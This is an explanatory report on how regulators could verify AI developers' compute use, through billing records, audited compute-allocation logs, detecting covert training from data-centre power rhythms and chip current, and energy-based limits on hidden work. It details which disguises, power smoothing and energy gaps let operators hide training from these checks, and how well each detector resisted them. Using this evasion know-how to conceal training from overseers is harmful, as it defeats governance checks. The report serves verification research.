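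Even when the developer and the cloud provider are separate companies, they may have close ties. Heim and colleagues point to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A cloud company that depends on one enormous customer has less reason to report it than a bank has to report one suspicious depositor among millions. The cloud company's records are still useful because a false account would require both companies to lie, and either could face penalties.

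This kind of monitoring is among the least burdensome for developers. Billing records do not contain weights or training data, and nobody new has to enter the building. The records do reveal when a developer is training and at what scale, which competitors would like to know. The burden would grow if governments adopted another of Heim and colleagues' suggestions and required cloud companies to cut off customers who break the rules, since an error could then stop a legitimate run.

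### A log of all the work

Notices about single runs and totals for single customers leave most of a developer's computing unexplained. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies account for all of it. They want to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing used to make models more capable, which works only if outsiders can check how the computing was used.

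Under their scheme, the company keeps a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also identifies the code, the datasets and any further jobs that the first one started. For inference, the log records which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output was later used in training. It also includes the conversation, unless an agreement with the customer forbids this.

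The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. The main division is between "capabilities" work, which makes models more able, and everything else. Dean and Larsen would have AI systems do much of the sorting, with people classifying some jobs by hand. They count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline.

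Their example of the resulting disclosure looks like this:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results then used in training | 2% |
| Other research and development, such as safety work | 4% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The company would publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. The breakdown would not show whether a particular run had crossed a legal threshold, but an auditor could determine this from the underlying log by adding up the entries for one model and applying the hardware formula.

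The disclosure would also describe a random sample of the projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Dean and Larsen suggest sampling about 30, with larger projects proportionately more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in this group went into improving capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were 2%, the chance would be 45% for one disclosure and 97% over six, provided the mislabelling continued and each sample was independent. Readers would catch the error only if they could recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

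An outside auditor then has to verify the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this into two tasks. The auditor must confirm that the computing it can see was used as the company claims, and that there is no other computing it cannot see. The log helps mainly with the first task, because an auditor cannot use it to find jobs that were never recorded.

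For the second task, the auditor needs an independent total to compare with the log. If a company owns a million chips, the logged time and the idle time should add up to a million chips' worth of hours. Delivery records or a chip registry could supply the total, but estimates from satellite images are too rough. A total for the company's own chips would also miss computing that it used elsewhere, which Dean and Larsen list among the loopholes that worry them most.

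### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, not a measurement from a working audit. In the blog post announcing the scheme, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they published quickly because of the urgency and are "not very confident in any given detail".

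If the figure is right, 6% would be a good result for the scheme's original purpose. If a company claimed to have cut its capabilities work from 66% of its computing to 20%, at least part of that reduction would have to be real.

An audit accurate to within 6% is much less useful for finding individual training runs. If a company has the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, these would pass the EU's compute threshold in about two and a half days and California's in 24 days. They would need about eight months to match the largest known runs, at roughly 10^27 FLOP. The audit could therefore make it hard for a company to complete a frontier-scale run quickly in secret, but it could not rule out smaller runs that still trigger legal duties.

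The threat of punishment may do as much as the audit to keep disclosures accurate. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with serious liability for false statements. They expect chief executives and boards to investigate their own companies more carefully if they might be liable. This is plausible within a country but not between rival states. Dean and Larsen also acknowledge that a company's leaders might not know about a conspiracy among their staff.

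The log would slow the chips very little, but it would reveal more than billing records do. A full set of entries would show an auditor which experiments a company considered worthwhile, what data it used and how it divided its effort, and would include many customers' conversations. The public would see only the percentages, but the auditor would need access to some of the company's most valuable information after the weights. A rival state's auditor would be very unlikely to get that access.

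Records can be much stronger evidence when the verifier can check them against something outside the operator's control. The verifier could re-run samples of the declared work and compare the results with those declared. It could also compare the log with physical measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) did this by checking the electric current a GPU drew against the work its operator had declared. Without such a check, a complete and internally consistent log may show only that the company prepared it carefully.

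## Recognising training from a data centre's power draw

Chips use electricity for every calculation, so a data centre's power draw is evidence about its computing that does not come from the operator's records. Researchers call this kind of physical trace a side channel. Ordinary electricity records are too coarse to separate training from inference, because they average the power over minutes or months. A meter that takes several readings a second also captures the unusually regular rises and falls in power that training a large model causes.

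Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested whether a verifier could use power or current readings to catch undeclared training. They reported high detection rates, even against many attempts at disguise. But one used simulated data centres, and the other two measured a single chip.

### Why training has a rhythm

Chips in a training run alternate between calculating and synchronising, which makes their power use rise and fall. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows this in power readings from a large training job. The paper explains that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can drop nearly to its idle level while it waits to synchronise.

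The swings are large because the chips work in step. Suppose 100,000 chips draw 700 watts each, and this falls by 30% during the wait, as in the model of training power in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). If all the chips drop together, the site's demand falls by 21 megawatts. If each chip varied by the same 210 watts at its own random times, most of the variation would cancel out, and the site's demand would typically fluctuate by less than 0.1 megawatts.

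Each cycle in power draw lasts from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. In Choukse and colleagues' readings, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second). Power also drops at regular, longer intervals when operators pause the run to save a copy of the weights, and it stays low until the copy is finished.

The rhythm of a data centre's power draw can be visible from outside the building. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings at a substation that serves a data centre. The team, mostly from the utility Dominion Energy, noticed the swings after a power line failed. They first looked like a sign of an unstable grid, but longer records showed that the data centre's own load was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) puts the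 cycle at about 0.4 hertz, or one every two and a half seconds. This is consistent with training, though a rhythm alone does not prove that the data centre is training a model.

Inference draws power less regularly than training. A chip processes a user's request in a short burst of heavy computation, then generates the answer one token at a time at lower power. Because groups of chips do this independently, the peaks in one rack tend to coincide with the troughs in another. According to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

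Inference can also make power rise and fall in a repeating cycle, as training does. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded 405 inference runs on small numbers of chips. In runs with a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests tended to start and finish together, and this cycle appeared. Irregular arrivals, like those from real users, changed the pattern more than any other factor tested. So ordinary chatbot traffic should rarely look like training, but a company running a million documents through a model overnight might produce a pattern closer to it.

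### Following a rhythm that drifts

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for a verifier with its own tamper-evident meter on a site's electricity supply. The operator has declared that the site mainly runs inference, with some small training jobs. The verifier wants to know whether a large training run has secretly replaced the inference.

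The rhythm of a real training run changes over time, which makes it harder to recognise by the obvious method of looking for one frequency at which the power varies much more than at others. An overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Over a five-minute recording, these changes in speed spread what would have been a sharp peak across many frequencies.

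Kimpson and colleagues' detector tracks the rhythm as its frequency changes. It splits the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long and starting 8 seconds after the last. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 evenly spaced frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then divides each of these values by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm to get the contrast. Variation ten times the median gives a contrast of 2.3.

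The result is a map with time along one side and frequency along the other. On this map, training appears as a bright line that wanders slowly up and down, and inference as scattered bright spots. The detector looks for the brightest path from one end to the other, with a penalty for changing frequency. Its score is:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's frequency position in frame j, L is the contrast at that point, and λ is the penalty, which Kimpson and colleagues set at 1. The formula adds up the contrast along a path, subtracts one for every step up or down in frequency, divides by the number of frames, and takes the highest result from any path. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best one without trying them all. At each frame, it keeps only the best route to each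 of the 23 frequencies.

Suppose a training run has a contrast of 2.3 in every frame, and its rhythm moves by one step 12 times during the five minutes. The path that follows it scores 2.3 − 12/36, or about 2.0. In the study, the alarm threshold was about 0.91, and an example of inference scored 0.73. Random bright spots do not add up to a high score, because jumping between them lowers the path's score.

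Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that 1% of simulated five-minute traces from compliant sites would set off a false alarm. If the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector caught every training trace when the rhythm's drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift they tried. A conventional test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was steady, but 59% with a typical drift of only 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4 hertz. Another conventional test, which needs an even steadier rhythm, never caught more than 3%.

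The meter can be quite simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second is nearly useless for a rhythm of one cycle a second, because every reading covers one whole rise and fall and comes out about the same. Detection with such a meter fell to 32%. Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast variations. With a sharp filter, it would need about 3.4 readings a second.

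Instruments this fast are already common on the electricity grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe grid monitors that report 30 or 60 times a second, and records from such monitors revealed the cycling load in Dominion's area. A verifier might therefore get useful readings from the grid connection without putting anything inside the data centre, at least for sites that do not generate their own power.

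### How well hiding worked

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator that knows exactly how the path-following detector works and disguises its training. They tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 combinations in all. In 43 of them, the detector still caught at least 95% of the five-minute traces. The fixed-frequency tests were much easier to fool, and one disguise hid 88% of traces from them without slowing the training. The most effective disguise they found against the path-following detector, a variant they added to the original eight, hid 73% of traces.

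A large run lasts for weeks, however, so the verifier gets many chances. It cannot simply wait for one trace to cross the threshold, because there are 288 five-minute traces in a day, and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every compliant site. Kimpson and colleagues instead accumulate the evidence. For each trace they calculate p, roughly the share of compliant traces that score at least as high, and turn it into a factor:

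factor = 1 / (2√p)

The test converts each trace's p-value into a factor, multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An unremarkable trace, with a p-value of one half, multiplies the total by about 0.7. A score that only one compliant trace in a hundred would reach multiplies it by 5, so five such traces in a row are enough for an alarm. The factors average one at a compliant site, so if the traces are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at compliant sites, the test gave three false alarms.

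Against the most effective disguise, this test caught 44% of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would probably never have caught 25 of the runs, however long it ran, because the product did not tend to grow for them. Whether the test caught a run depended largely on how fast the run's natural rhythm was.

To measure how much extra compute disguise requires, the researchers trained a small language model with 30 million weights, with and without the disguise. With it, the chip was just as busy but the model learned less from each operation, so training needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. After the researchers tuned the settings for both versions, the disguised one still needed 81% more. Another disguise needed 267% more compute, and the day-long test detected every such run within six hours.

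A penalty of 93% would be a serious obstacle to a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, because the operator would need extra computing almost equal to what the largest known runs use. It would matter much less for a run just over the EU's threshold. At the site Lee studied, hiding a run of GPT-4's size would lengthen it by less than a day and a half. Nobody knows whether the penalty is the same for large models, or whether a better disguise exists.

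The size of the site matters too. In Kimpson and colleagues' main simulations, the training run accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power. Their detector also worked at 20%, the smallest share they tried. But a run of GPT-4's size, spread over a month at the site Lee studied, would take up far less than 20%.

### Compliant sites that look like training

The main weakness of this evidence is that Kimpson and colleagues generated all the power traces with a model rather than recording them at a data centre. The training half of the model comes from Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements but could not test it against a real facility because operators do not share such data. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against measured traces. They designed its power draw to vary widely but without a steady rhythm. The 1% false-alarm rate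 therefore applies to compliant sites whose inference draws power irregularly, but Wang and colleagues have recorded some inference with a steady rhythm.

The researchers also simulated five regular loads that involve no training, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. They tested these with three more elaborate detectors, which use several features of a trace instead of just the path. All three classed each load as training at least 97% of the time. Better analysis of the same readings can't fully fix this, because two loads that draw power in the same way produce the same readings.

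Some of these look-alikes occur in real equipment. In measurements of an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the chip's own power management made its power draw rise and fall at a rate that varied between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz. This should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on different chips are not synchronised. Servers that only read incoming requests, or that work through a large batch of test questions, are a more likely source of false alarms.

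A verifier could record a site's power draw for a while when it knows that no large training run is under way, and use those readings to set the detection threshold. It could also list the frequencies at which the site's power draw varies for harmless reasons, and ignore them. Both steps need more cooperation than metering alone, and the detector could miss training that shows up at an ignored frequency. The detector will also flag any training the operator is allowed to do, and it cannot tell whether a run is above a legal threshold. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines the separate question of how many operations a site has run.

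### Measuring a single chip

A sensor next to a chip picks up much more than a meter at the edge of the site. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cables, which let them measure the current without cutting the cables, and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

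They made 930 of these recordings with ordinary workloads. For each of 17 openly available AI models, they recorded inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 other conditions, such as sorting numbers, copying memory or leaving the chip idle. A classifier made of many decision trees then labelled each recording as training, inference or neither. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

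The clearest sign of training was the step that updates the model's weights, which inference doesn't have. During this step the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so it draws less current and the current fluctuates differently. The facility meter picks up a different signal, which comes mainly from thousands of chips waiting for one another. A chip that trains alone has no such waits, and on the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

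The 10-megahertz probe was faster than necessary. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only about 38,000 readings a second. A more important limitation is that their inference recordings cover only the stage in which a model reads text, not the token-by-token writing that takes up most of each chatbot request.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. A classifier trained only on ordinary recordings detected one disguise every time, but the hardest one only 30–74% of the time. They then trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, and the hardest 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in current during a weight update raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule after seeing what the classifier had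 missed, so the 48–88% range is a better guide to how well it would detect a disguise that nobody had anticipated.

These disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The slowdown was broadly similar in the facility simulations, although the disguises and equipment were different.

### Checking for anything undeclared

A classifier like this needs examples of training, preferably including every way an operator might disguise it. In the supply-current study, Kimpson avoided this need by building a detector using only examples of permitted work. The detector raises an alarm when it measures anything sufficiently different. To evade it, an operator has to make training look like one particular declared job, which is harder than making it look unlike training in general.

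The study again used one H200, with a similar probe that took about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work was a small language model processing requests and generating answers, plus idle time. The detector repeatedly split the recordings of this work at random and scored each five-second window as more unusual the more quickly it was separated from the rest. Kimpson set the threshold using other recordings of declared work.

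The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways that it had not learned from. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was writing answers and 0.1% of those in which the chip was idle.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked wrong. The test recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after they began, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

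That false-alarm rate is weak evidence about busy chips, because the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of those 8.8 hours. Even if the rate held for busy chips, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour in total. A verifier would have to wait until many chips raised the alarm together before acting, and nobody has tested such a system. The test also left out the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, and none of the disguises it included was adapted to the detector.

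The method also depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, a nuisance that the verifier would at least notice. A more dangerous failure occurred when the recordings used to fit the detector lacked idle time but those used to set the threshold included it. Idle time then looked so unusual that it pushed the threshold up, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes without raising any false alarms. Recordings that contained some training could also make the monitor miss episodes with no sign of a fault.

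Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the operator makes the recordings, and occasionally check the monitor by running known training on the chip. The recordings also need to cover several days, because when the detector used recordings from only one day, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson's operator had only one model to declare. A company that serves dozens of models and changes them every week would have to keep updating its declarations, and an alarm would often mean only that someone had run something new.

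### At the grid connection or inside the server

The three experiments are not directly comparable, but side by side they give an idea of what each position offers.

| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of sensor | Site's electricity supply | Cables to one chip | Cables to one chip |
| Source of data | Simulation | Measurement | Measurement |
| Readings a second | 20 (2 are enough) | 10 million | About 200,000 |
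| Length of one trace | 5 minutes | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Undisguised training | At least 96% detected | 97% accuracy across all workloads | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Hardest disguise tested | 27% of traces, 87% of runs in a day | 48–88%, or at least 98% with extra rule | At least 99.9% flagged |

A facility meter is among the least intrusive instruments a verifier could ask for. A technician can clamp it onto an incoming cable without opening a server or slowing any chip, and one meter covers everything the cable supplies. It also reveals little about what happens inside any one machine. Detailed power traces from individual chips may reveal more about a model, so an operator would have better reason to object to those.

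A data centre's overall power draw shows less detail than the power draw of its individual chips. A chip can change its power draw within millionths of a second, but Cheerla and Yogarathnam explain that power supplies smooth out changes faster than about a twentieth of a second before they reach the rest of the site. This would remove most of the detail that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses. The facility detector relies on the slow rhythm of synchronised training because it survives this smoothing.

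A probe at the chip works even if the chips do not work in step, and it can give a result in seconds. But someone has to open the server to fit it, and then make sure nobody tampers with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require the regulator to monitor continuously on site. The chips can already report their own power draw without a probe, but the reports pass through software that the operator controls.

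Fitting a probe to every chip at a large site would be a huge job, but a random sample might be enough. If a hidden run used 5% of the chips, 100 randomly placed probes would have a 99.4% chance of monitoring at least one of those chips. This works only if the operator cannot tell which chips the verifier has chosen, which is hard to ensure when the probes are visible clamps on cables in the operator's own building.

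It is also unclear whether a detector developed on one chip will work on another. Kimpson tried two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings, which came from the same model of chip. One classified every window of declared request-reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden training runs completely. Differences in the workloads and measuring equipment may explain these failures, but a verifier would face such differences at every site.

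### When the grid wants smooth power

Grid operators object to the large, regular power swings that the facility detector needs, because they can damage generators and destabilise power lines. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, the American utility Southern Company limits a data centre's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. The 21-megawatt swing in the earlier example would probably exceed that limit. Data centres are therefore installing equipment and software that smooth their power draw, to satisfy grid operators rather than to hide training.

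Mild smoothing of the power draw may do little harm to detection. Choukse and colleagues describe a setting on recent Nvidia chips that stops their power from falling below a chosen floor. Even the highest floor leaves swings of at least 20% of a chip's rated power. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that does a similar job on real training runs. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, removing half of the variation around the training frequency made almost no difference, because the detector looks for a rhythm that stands out from its surroundings, whatever its size. Removing at least 90% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz cut detection to between 45% and 63%.

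Batteries or other energy storage could remove the rhythm altogether by charging while the chips wait and discharging while they calculate. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this, but they accept that it would defeat a meter on the grid side. A verifier could then place a second meter between the storage and the chips, or meter the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

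Both solutions are easy if the storage is a large battery outside the building. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that the best place for it is inside each server rack. If the industry follows that advice, the verifier's meters will have to go into the racks as well, and the method will be much less convenient. The operator would also have an innocent explanation for a perfectly flat power trace. Agreeing on where to put the meters and smoothing equipment while a site is being designed would be much easier than adding meters to thousands of finished racks.

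## How much hidden computing a power meter cannot rule out

The rhythm of a site's power draw can show that it is training a model, but not how much computing it does. Compute accounting depends on knowing how much, because the verifier has to check that the declared work explains everything the chips did. Chips use electricity whenever they calculate. If every operation used the same amount of electricity, a verifier could divide the site's total energy use by that amount to get the number of operations, then subtract the declared ones to find how many were hidden.

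In practice, the energy per operation varies too much for this. Baker and colleagues found no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements outside it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham have since calculated that the hidden work a power meter on an Nvidia A100 cannot rule out might exceed what the chip could do at full speed in the number format of its declared work. Much more access and some assumptions about the hidden work would reduce that amount to about 6% of the chip's capacity.

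### Why the same energy buys different amounts of computing

A chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1. The energy for one operation is roughly:

energy per operation = α × (C / N) × V²

C is the capacitance of the chip's circuits (how much charge they hold at a given voltage), α is the share of that capacitance that switches in one clock tick, N is the number of operations per tick, and V is the supply voltage. The clock speed does not appear because a faster chip draws more power but finishes sooner. It still matters indirectly, since chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster.

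The number format has the largest effect on the energy per operation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. In tests on an A100, changing only the format varied the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5.

A chip's power use also depends on the data it processes. If a circuit repeatedly multiplies by the same number, few of its bits change, so it uses little energy. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues had an A100 multiply large tables of numbers, first with all the entries in each table identical and then with random entries. Average power rose from 239 to 398 watts, or 67%, although the chip did slightly fewer operations a second. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's tests, the choice of data changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88.

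They estimate that voltage could add another factor of about 1.5, but they could not test this because the computing centre did not let them control the clock. Fetching data from more distant memory added only 4%, though they expect a larger effect in work that uses memory more heavily. Across all the combinations they measured, one operation took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range.

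An honest operator's energy use also changes for ordinary reasons. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports the effect of lowering the clock speed of chips that were training language models on their own scored answers. In the best case, on H100s, this cut the energy per training token by 28% and slowed the work by only 0.4%. If the operator then returned to the default clock speed, a verifier expecting the lower energy use would see energy per token rise by 39%.

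Even at a more uniform operating point, a single rate for converting energy to computation is unreliable. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that assuming a fixed energy per FLOP on Nvidia's newer B200 gave errors of 5.9% on average and 25% at worst. The paper's model reduced the average error to 0.7%, but it needs counts of events inside the chip, which a meter on the power cable cannot measure.

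The declared number of operations can also be too low for an energy check if it leaves out calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The European Commission allows this omission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

### Two limits on hidden work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* considers one chip over a fixed period. The operator declares D operations and may have run X more in secret. The verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed in some other way that the declared operations ran. The verifier does not know how much energy each operation took, or how much the chip used just by being switched on.

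If each declared operation takes energy r, each hidden one takes q, and the idle chip uses I over the period, then:

total energy = r × D + q × X + I

The verifier has grounds for an alarm only if the total is more than honest work could explain. Honest work could have taken at most r_max per operation, on top of the highest idle energy, I_max. So there is no alarm as long as:

r × D + q × X + I ≤ r_max × D + I_max

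Rearranging this gives the amount of hidden work that would fit:

X ≤ [(r_max − r) × D + (I_max − I)] / q

The verifier does not know r, q or I, so it has to assume the lowest plausible value of each to avoid underestimating the hidden work. The numerator is then the energy that the verifier cannot account for, and dividing it by the lowest q gives the maximum number of operations that this energy could power.

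It helps to express everything as a share of M, the number of operations the chip could do in the period at its peak speed for the declared format. Let u be D/M, the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. The energy limit becomes:

X/M ≤ s × u + b

s = (r_max − r_min) / q_min

b = (I_max − I_min) / (q_min × M)

Uncertainty about the declared work makes s larger, and uncertainty about idle power makes b larger.

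Time sets the other limit. Even at peak speed, the declared work occupies a share u of the period, which leaves 1 − u. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then:

X/M ≤ γ × (1 − u)

Hidden work has to fit within both limits, so β, the largest amount that the meter cannot rule out, is the smaller of the two:

β = min[s × u + b, γ × (1 − u)]

A busier chip leaves more unexplained energy but less spare time. As u rises, the energy limit goes up and the time limit goes down, so β is greatest where they meet, at u = (γ − b)/(s + γ). Its value there is:

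β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

The verifier has to plan for this worst case, because the operator chooses how busy to keep the chip.

### The A100 example

Kimpson, Baker and Graham assume that the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. This narrows the energy used per declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. To estimate the energy used per hidden operation, they compared ten-second periods that differed only in the amount of extra computing, and measured how much the total energy rose as that amount increased. The lowest value consistent with their results was 0.51 picojoules, for 8-bit operations.

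The idle chip drew anything from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for a 5% error in the meter widened this range to 41.2 watts. Nvidia's published peak speed is 312 × 10^12 operations a second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit numbers, so γ is 2. This gives:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 / (0.51 × 10^−12 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 0.26

β = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

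The worst case occurs when declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The chip then does about 131 × 10^12 declared operations a second, which could draw 144 to 287 watts. That leaves 143 watts unexplained, and uncertainty about idle power adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, those 184 watts could power about 361 × 10^12 hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The remaining 58% of the chip's time is just enough to run them at the 8-bit speed.

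A value above one means that the verifier cannot rule out an undeclared workload with more operations than the whole chip could have done in its declared format. Such a workload is within the chip's limits because the capacity M counts 16-bit operations, while the hidden ones are 8-bit operations, which the chip can do twice as fast.

If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, β falls to 0.66. Kimpson, Baker and Graham consider this a reasonable assumption for secret training of a leading model on these chips, because they don't think that 8-bit integers are suitable for it. (The 8-bit formats that developers use for training on newer chips are floating-point formats, which the A100 tests did not cover.)

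An ordinary training run is close to the worst case if it achieves the 40% of its chips' peak speed that outside estimates often assume. The chips lose much of the other 60% to waiting for data and for each other, so that part is not free for other work. But the verifier cannot tell this from the total energy.

The problem may be greater on newer chips, which have faster low-precision formats. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the peak speed for 4-bit numbers is four times the 16-bit speed on Nvidia's B200 and six times on the B300. If s and b stayed at their A100 values, β would rise to about 1.6 on the B200 and 1.8 on the B300. But s and b would probably change too, so they need to be measured on these chips.

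### How much the researchers managed to hide

The formula combines the lowest idle power with the least energy-intensive declared and hidden work, but a real chip might not be able to achieve all three at once. To see how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers compared honest and cheating runs that used nearly the same energy. The largest hidden load that passed the verifier's test took up 41% of the chip's capacity. Declared work took up 21.6% of capacity in that run, and the formula's limit for hidden work at that level is 72%.

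The hidden work was simple arithmetic rather than model training, and the run passed the test by less than 1%. So the experiment shows that a substantial number of operations can go undetected by an energy check, but not that an operator could hide the same amount of useful training.

The upper figure is also less certain than it looks. The chip's clock stayed within 3% of one speed while the researchers measured the declared work, so their range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules leaves out most of the effect of voltage. If lower voltage reduced the bottom of that range by the full factor of 1.5, β would rise to about 1.3. At the clock speed used in the tests, the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a large amount of hidden computing.

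### What more access buys

The researchers then calculated how far β would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row of the table includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | What this requires | β |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | A meter and a check on the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy used by the declared work when re-run | Code and data for the re-run | About 1 |
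| Clock speed and where the data sit in memory | Trusted readings or fixed settings | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as a measured AI workload | An assumption | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold during the period | An assumption | 0.059 |
| Idle power, measured directly | A trusted channel on site | 0.030 |

The first row assumes that the verifier knows the number format as well as the meter reading. Without the format, the verifier would have to allow for the whole 25-fold range of energy per operation, and could infer very little from the reading about how much computing was done.

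A verifier could re-run the declared work on its own chips to measure how much energy it takes with the real data. In principle this removes the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, leaving only the difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They allow a gap of 0.05 picojoules, which gives the 0.34 in the table. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, their example for chips from different makers, would give 0.54.

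But this works only if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Otherwise the verifier does not know the voltage, and its estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.5. β then stays near one, so the operator would have handed over its code and data for almost no gain in certainty.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham list three ways to learn the clock speed: signed readings from the chip, a rule that fixes the speed, or an antenna near the rack that picks up the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They consider none of these ready to use. Fixing the speed would also prevent the operator from choosing it, and could waste electricity, since Sharma and colleagues found that the most efficient speed depends on the job.

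The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, requires no further access. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. The researchers therefore measured part of a small language model as it processed real text, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. If hidden work uses at least that much, the same unexplained energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations. That assumption is plausible for work of this kind, but they tested only two versions of it, and neither was training. Other useful work might use less energy per operation.

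Reducing β to 0.059 assumes that a chip kept busy throughout the period cannot have had the idle power of a cold one. This assumption narrows the idle range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. Idle power accounts for about 70% of the remaining uncertainty, so measuring it directly would halve β again.

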